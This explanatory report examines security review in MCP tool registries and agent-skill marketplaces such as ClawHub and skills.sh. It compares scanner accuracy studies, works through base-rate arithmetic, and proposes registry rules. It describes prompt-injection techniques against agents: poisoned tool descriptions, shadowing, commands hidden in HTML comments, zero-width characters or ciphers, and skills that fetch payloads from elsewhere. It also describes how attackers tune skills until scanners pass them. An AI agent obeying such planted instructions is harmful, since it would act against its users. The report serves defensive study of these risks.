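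There is a good case for this division of work. When it announced the registry, Model Context Protocol (2025) argued that different users have different needs and that each marketplace should choose servers for its own users. A bank and a hobbyist would probably want different rules, and a community project has few people to enforce them. But users may see the word "official" and assume that someone has reviewed the servers.

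### Reviewed catalogues and open marketplaces

GitHub runs one of the curated directories. According to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, a developer first publishes a server in the official registry and then emails GitHub to ask for inclusion. Docker already had its own directory when the official registry launched, according to heise's *MCP Registry launched*.

ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills, began as the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Snyk reported in 2026 that publishing there required only a skill file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. ClawHub has since added automated scanners.

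| Directory | What a publisher needs | Security review | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Left to others | 21,643 servers in August 2026 |
| GitHub MCP Registry | An entry in the official registry and GitHub's agreement | GitHub selects the servers | 57 servers in April 2026 |
| ClawHub | A skill file and a GitHub account at least a week old | Three automated scanners | 85,130 skills in a 2026 crawl |

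A registry's size largely determines what kind of review is possible. The servers drawn at random from the official registry had an average of about 14 tools each. At that rate, GitHub's catalogue would contain about 800 tool definitions, which one person could read in a few days. The official registry's servers would offer about 300,000, and providers could change any of them the day after a review.

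The company Stacklok combines automated checks with manual review to curate its ToolHive registry. It scores each project against written criteria, including licence, number of maintainers and GitHub stars. It labels projects "Verified" or "Experimental/Community" and repeats the automated checks regularly, so a project's standing can change after it enters the registry.

Some large marketplaces depend on scanners to check skills. ClawHub uses one from NVIDIA, one from Tencent and one of its own. Skills.sh, the directory that hosted the cloned Paperclip skills, uses three commercial services. SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, has no scanner. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports these details and tests how well such scanners work. Marketplaces may use scan results to warn users, limit a skill's visibility or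 restrict its distribution.

### When a scanner calls almost everything risky

The largest test of scanners for MCP servers found their warnings unreliable. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,000 of them running. Existing scanners reported that 96.89% of servers were risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also disagreed with one another.

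Warnings are little help in choosing between servers when nearly every server has one. Even a correct warning does not necessarily mean a server is malicious, because many scanners also look for accidental security flaws.

The security company Trend Micro had similar problems when it used AI to look for such flaws in about 19,000 servers. In *Hunt Them All*, the company's first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second removed those that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and judged 438 to be real. People reviewed the 438 and confirmed 93, or 21%. Those 93 are about 4% of the sample, but the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the cases the third agent rejected.

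Tool descriptions are particularly hard to scan for malicious instructions because legitimate descriptions contain instructions too. AppSec Santa, a security website, ran pattern-matching rules on 433 tools from 33 servers. The rules raised 27 alerts, of which only 6 were genuine concerns. Most of the others flagged either ordinary usage instructions or functions the developer intended.

### A simple scanner for tool descriptions

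Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that reads each description when a server registers its tools. It looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and instruction patterns such as a command verb followed by a tool name or web address. They ran it on the 45 attack scenarios from their study of agent frameworks and on 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Honest descriptions flagged |
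|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction check accounted for every detection, so running it alone would have caught just as many attacks and raised a third fewer false alarms. The encoding check missed the attacks because it looked for common formats and they used a simple letter-substitution cipher. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server. Such mentions resemble shadowing, but they are good documentation, for example when they recommend the other tool for a different kind of file.

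Shaikh and Montaruli explain that the 25 scenarios that got through either put the command outside the description, for example in a tool's output, or worded it in a way the rules did not cover. Some phrased the command as a company policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. A developer could add a rule for each, but policy statements and foreign languages also appear in legitimate descriptions, so these rules would probably cause more false alarms.

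### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% may sound acceptable, but its effect depends on how many of the scanned tools are malicious. Let $p$ be the share of tools that are malicious, $s$ the share of malicious tools that the scanner flags, and $f$ the share of honest tools that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

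Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools and 50 of them are malicious, so $p$ is 0.5%. At Shaikh and Montaruli's rates, the scanner flags 44.4% of the 50 malicious tools, or about 22. It also flags 7.2% of the 9,950 benign tools, or about 716. Only 22 of the 738 alerts, about 3%, are correct, and the scanner misses the other 28 malicious tools.

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 45 scenarios cover many techniques but are not a sample of real attacks, and attackers may favour techniques the scanner misses. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 125 honest descriptions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 13%, which would mean about 400 to 1,300 false alarms.

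Even so, the scanner could help a registry decide which tools to review first. A flagged tool is six times as likely to be malicious as a tool picked at random. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 123 hours, or three working weeks, to review all 738 alerts, compared with about 1,670 hours for all 10,000 tools. Automatically rejecting every flagged tool would be much worse, because the registry would reject 716 harmless tools to stop 22 malicious ones.

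### Scanners that use language models

Scanners that use a language model do better than those that use only fixed rules, although the best evidence concerns skills, not tool definitions. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some detectors use only fixed rules, some add a language model, and some have an agent inspect the skill's whole folder. The table shows selected results, and its last column applies each detector's rates to the same example of 50 malicious entries among 10,000.

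| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills blocked | Real alerts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with the Qwen3.6 model | 93.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector, with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 2.1% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
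| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |

ClawHub's own rules raised no false alarms but missed 820 of the 886 malicious skills. The 100% in the last column depends heavily on the absence of false alarms, which was measured on only 591 skills, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, the example would have 50 false alarms and only about 7% of alerts would be real, much the same as for skill-vetter. Skill-vetter had the best overall balance of the detectors, but none of the marketplaces in the study used it.

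The share of skills that are malicious is also uncertain. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, or 1.9%. An earlier study cited by Yang and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. With skill-vetter's rates, 22% of alerts would be real if 1.9% of skills were malicious, but only about 2% would be if 0.16% were. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills, they confirmed deliberate attacks in only 95.

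On ClawHub, NVIDIA's scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of skills, and Tencent's reported a high-risk finding in 28.0%. Most of the flagged skills are probably not malicious, so users who see these warnings often may learn to ignore them.

Stronger models did not always give better results. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills than Qwen3.6, but it blocked 30.8% of legitimate ones, while Qwen3.6 blocked 6.3%. GPT-5.4 also cost about 51 cents per skill, while Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent. At those prices, scanning all 85,130 ClawHub skills once would cost roughly $43,000 with GPT-5.4 and $100 with Qwen3.6.

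### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues read the scanners' reports to find out why the scanners failed. The most common cause of false alarms, at 36%, was access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Distinguishing this from theft requires knowing whose key it is and where it should go.

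Detectors that used a language model often found the malicious instruction but allowed the skill anyway, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. Skill-vetter had 177 misses across three models, and in 92 of them it dismissed malicious instructions because the skill's folder contained no code that carried them out. But an agent can follow written instructions to download the code from somewhere else, as one did with the setup guide in the cloned Paperclip skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA raised no alarm about AIR's demonstration skill, which also kept its instructions elsewhere.

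The same scanner can also produce different verdicts on the same skill. In three runs on one set of skills from public marketplaces, Tencent's scanner changed its verdict at least once on 64.3% of the skills, and skill-vetter did so on 33.3%. An attacker whose skill fails might therefore get it accepted by submitting it again. Several of these scanners are open source, so an attacker can also run them privately and revise the skill until it passes.

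Some errors are easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter based on its earlier mistakes. On 150 new honest skills, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from about 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. But the improvement did not extend to every model and dataset. On a benchmark the researchers had not used before, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the revised version missed about 114. Its 93% detection rate in the main test is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

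### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones in *MalSkillBench*. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that the attack worked. Another 703 came from public sources but were much less varied, with 81% coming from two accounts and most belonging to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

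VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on the public samples alone. The share of malicious skills it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two. It was good at recognising a campaign that security companies already knew about, but much worse at detecting new attacks. A marketplace that chose its scanner based on past incidents could easily overestimate its protection.

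The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used malicious code but did far worse on those that used written commands. That weakness matters more for tool definitions, which contain only text. Some scanners built for ordinary software packages were almost useless because they flagged too many harmless skills, in one case 3,979 out of 4,000.

How a scanner's alerts are used to classify skills can matter just as much. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner without a language model and classified a skill as malicious based on its number of alerts, using a threshold set for the test. The scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, which used the severity of alerts instead, the rules caught only 36% of malicious skills and flagged 12% of benign ones. The datasets also differed, but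 a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a detection.

Scanners for MCP servers have similar blind spots. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Many of the servers were malicious in other parts, such as their configuration or startup code, which a scanner focused on descriptions may not examine.

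Human reviewers can also miss attacks. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for a series on malicious skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers those that conceal commands from reviewers. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes commands hidden in HTML comments, which disappear when a website displays the file as a formatted page, and commands written in characters with no visible width. Reviewers therefore need to see the raw text that the agent will receive.

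### What a passing mark is worth

In the example of 10,000 tools, passing Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner lowers the chance that a tool is malicious from 0.5% to 0.3%. With skill-vetter's rates from the main test, passing would lower it to about 0.04%. The second result is useful only if attackers have not tested their work against the scanner first, and users see the same green "pass" label in both cases.

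A campaign that AIR called TrojanPony benefited from this kind of false assurance. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker published imitations of popular skills for coding agents. Each included a genuine, signed update program from the text editor Notepad++, and that program loaded a malicious file placed next to it. In late November 2026, skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills and showed three independent security audits as passed. A user who checked the update program's signature would also have found it valid.

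Three audits are much safer than one only if the scanners make different mistakes. If each scanner misses 10% of malicious skills and their errors are unrelated, 1 malicious skill in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same skills, 1 in 10 does. A more informative label would give the date of each scan and what it covered, such as "code and text checked on 3 November; linked pages not checked".

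### What strict curation costs

Human review can catch more than a scanner, but it limits who gets listed. Criteria such as Stacklok's minimum numbers of stars and maintainers favour projects that are already popular. A project with several maintainers is less likely to be abandoned, but a new tool by one developer may be better and safer than an established one, and its developer may struggle to attract users if it isn't listed. Popularity can also mislead people, as it did with AIR's demonstration skill.

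Large providers have an advantage when a catalogue starts with its operator's business partners. GitHub launched its registry with endorsements from executives at HashiCorp and Dynatrace, two established software companies, and included its own server. This is not improper, and starting with known companies makes impersonation harder. However, a company that chooses which servers to list has a reason to favour its own. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make favouritism easier to spot. The official registry lets a publisher challenge a removal publicly on GitHub.

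Review also takes time. The scans in Yang and colleagues' study took between a fraction of a second and about four and a half minutes per skill, so most of the delay would come from human reviewers. A registry that reviews only new entries avoids most of this delay but misses rug pulls. If it reviews every update, users have to wait for security fixes, and the provider of a remote server can still change its tools without waiting for review.

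The workload may still be manageable. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions to major skill platforms rose from fewer than 50 to more than 500 within weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, 500 submissions produce about 36 false alarms a day, which would take six hours to review at ten minutes each. A company could hire someone for this, but a volunteer project might not find anyone willing to do it every day. The project could review the most used entries first, since those could harm the most people, and label the rest as unreviewed.

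Very strict rules could also lead developers who can't find a tool in the approved catalogue to install it directly from GitHub or npm, where nobody has reviewed it for use with agents. An organisation can forbid this, but it then needs a quick way for employees to request new tools.

### Rules that need no judgement of intent

A registry or host can also reduce the influence of descriptions without deciding whether a provider is honest. The same rules apply to every provider, so no one is falsely accused and well-known companies get no advantage.

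A registry could require providers to state a tool's limits in separate fields, such as the largest file it accepts or the number of results it returns. In Wang's experiments, this helped the weaker of two models choose a tool that could do the job. Software can test many of these limits. If a provider says its search tool returns 20 results, the registry can send a few requests and count the results. Other limits, such as how long a provider stores data, cannot be checked from outside. People would also have to agree on the fields for each kind of tool, which is easy for file size but harder for translation quality.

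Hosts could also randomise the order in which the model sees tools, which would spread the advantage of a good position evenly across providers over many requests. This would not improve any single choice, because the model may still pick a tool for its place in the list. Shuffling can also raise costs, since many AI services charge less for text that stays the same between requests. Shuffling once per session would avoid most of the extra cost.

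Providers could put marketing text in a separate field that the registry shows to people but the host withholds from the model. They could then promote their tools without directly affecting the agent's choice. Some would still put praise in the factual description, so this separation works best if the factual description is short and has a fixed format. The official registry already limits the length of free-text fields in its listings, but those fields describe servers, and it would need to collect tool definitions before it could limit their length too. Length limits alone would not stop hidden commands, since only 2 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios had descriptions longer than 500 characters.

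Limiting how many tools one provider can place in a search result would hinder attacks like ToolFlood, which fill the whole short list. If a search returns five tools and each verified namespace can supply only one, the attacker needs five namespaces to fill the list. GitHub accounts are free, so this is a small obstacle unless the registry counts only domains, which cost money, or accounts above a minimum age. Either condition would also exclude some honest newcomers. The limit would also force a provider with several different tools for one task to choose which of them can appear in the results.
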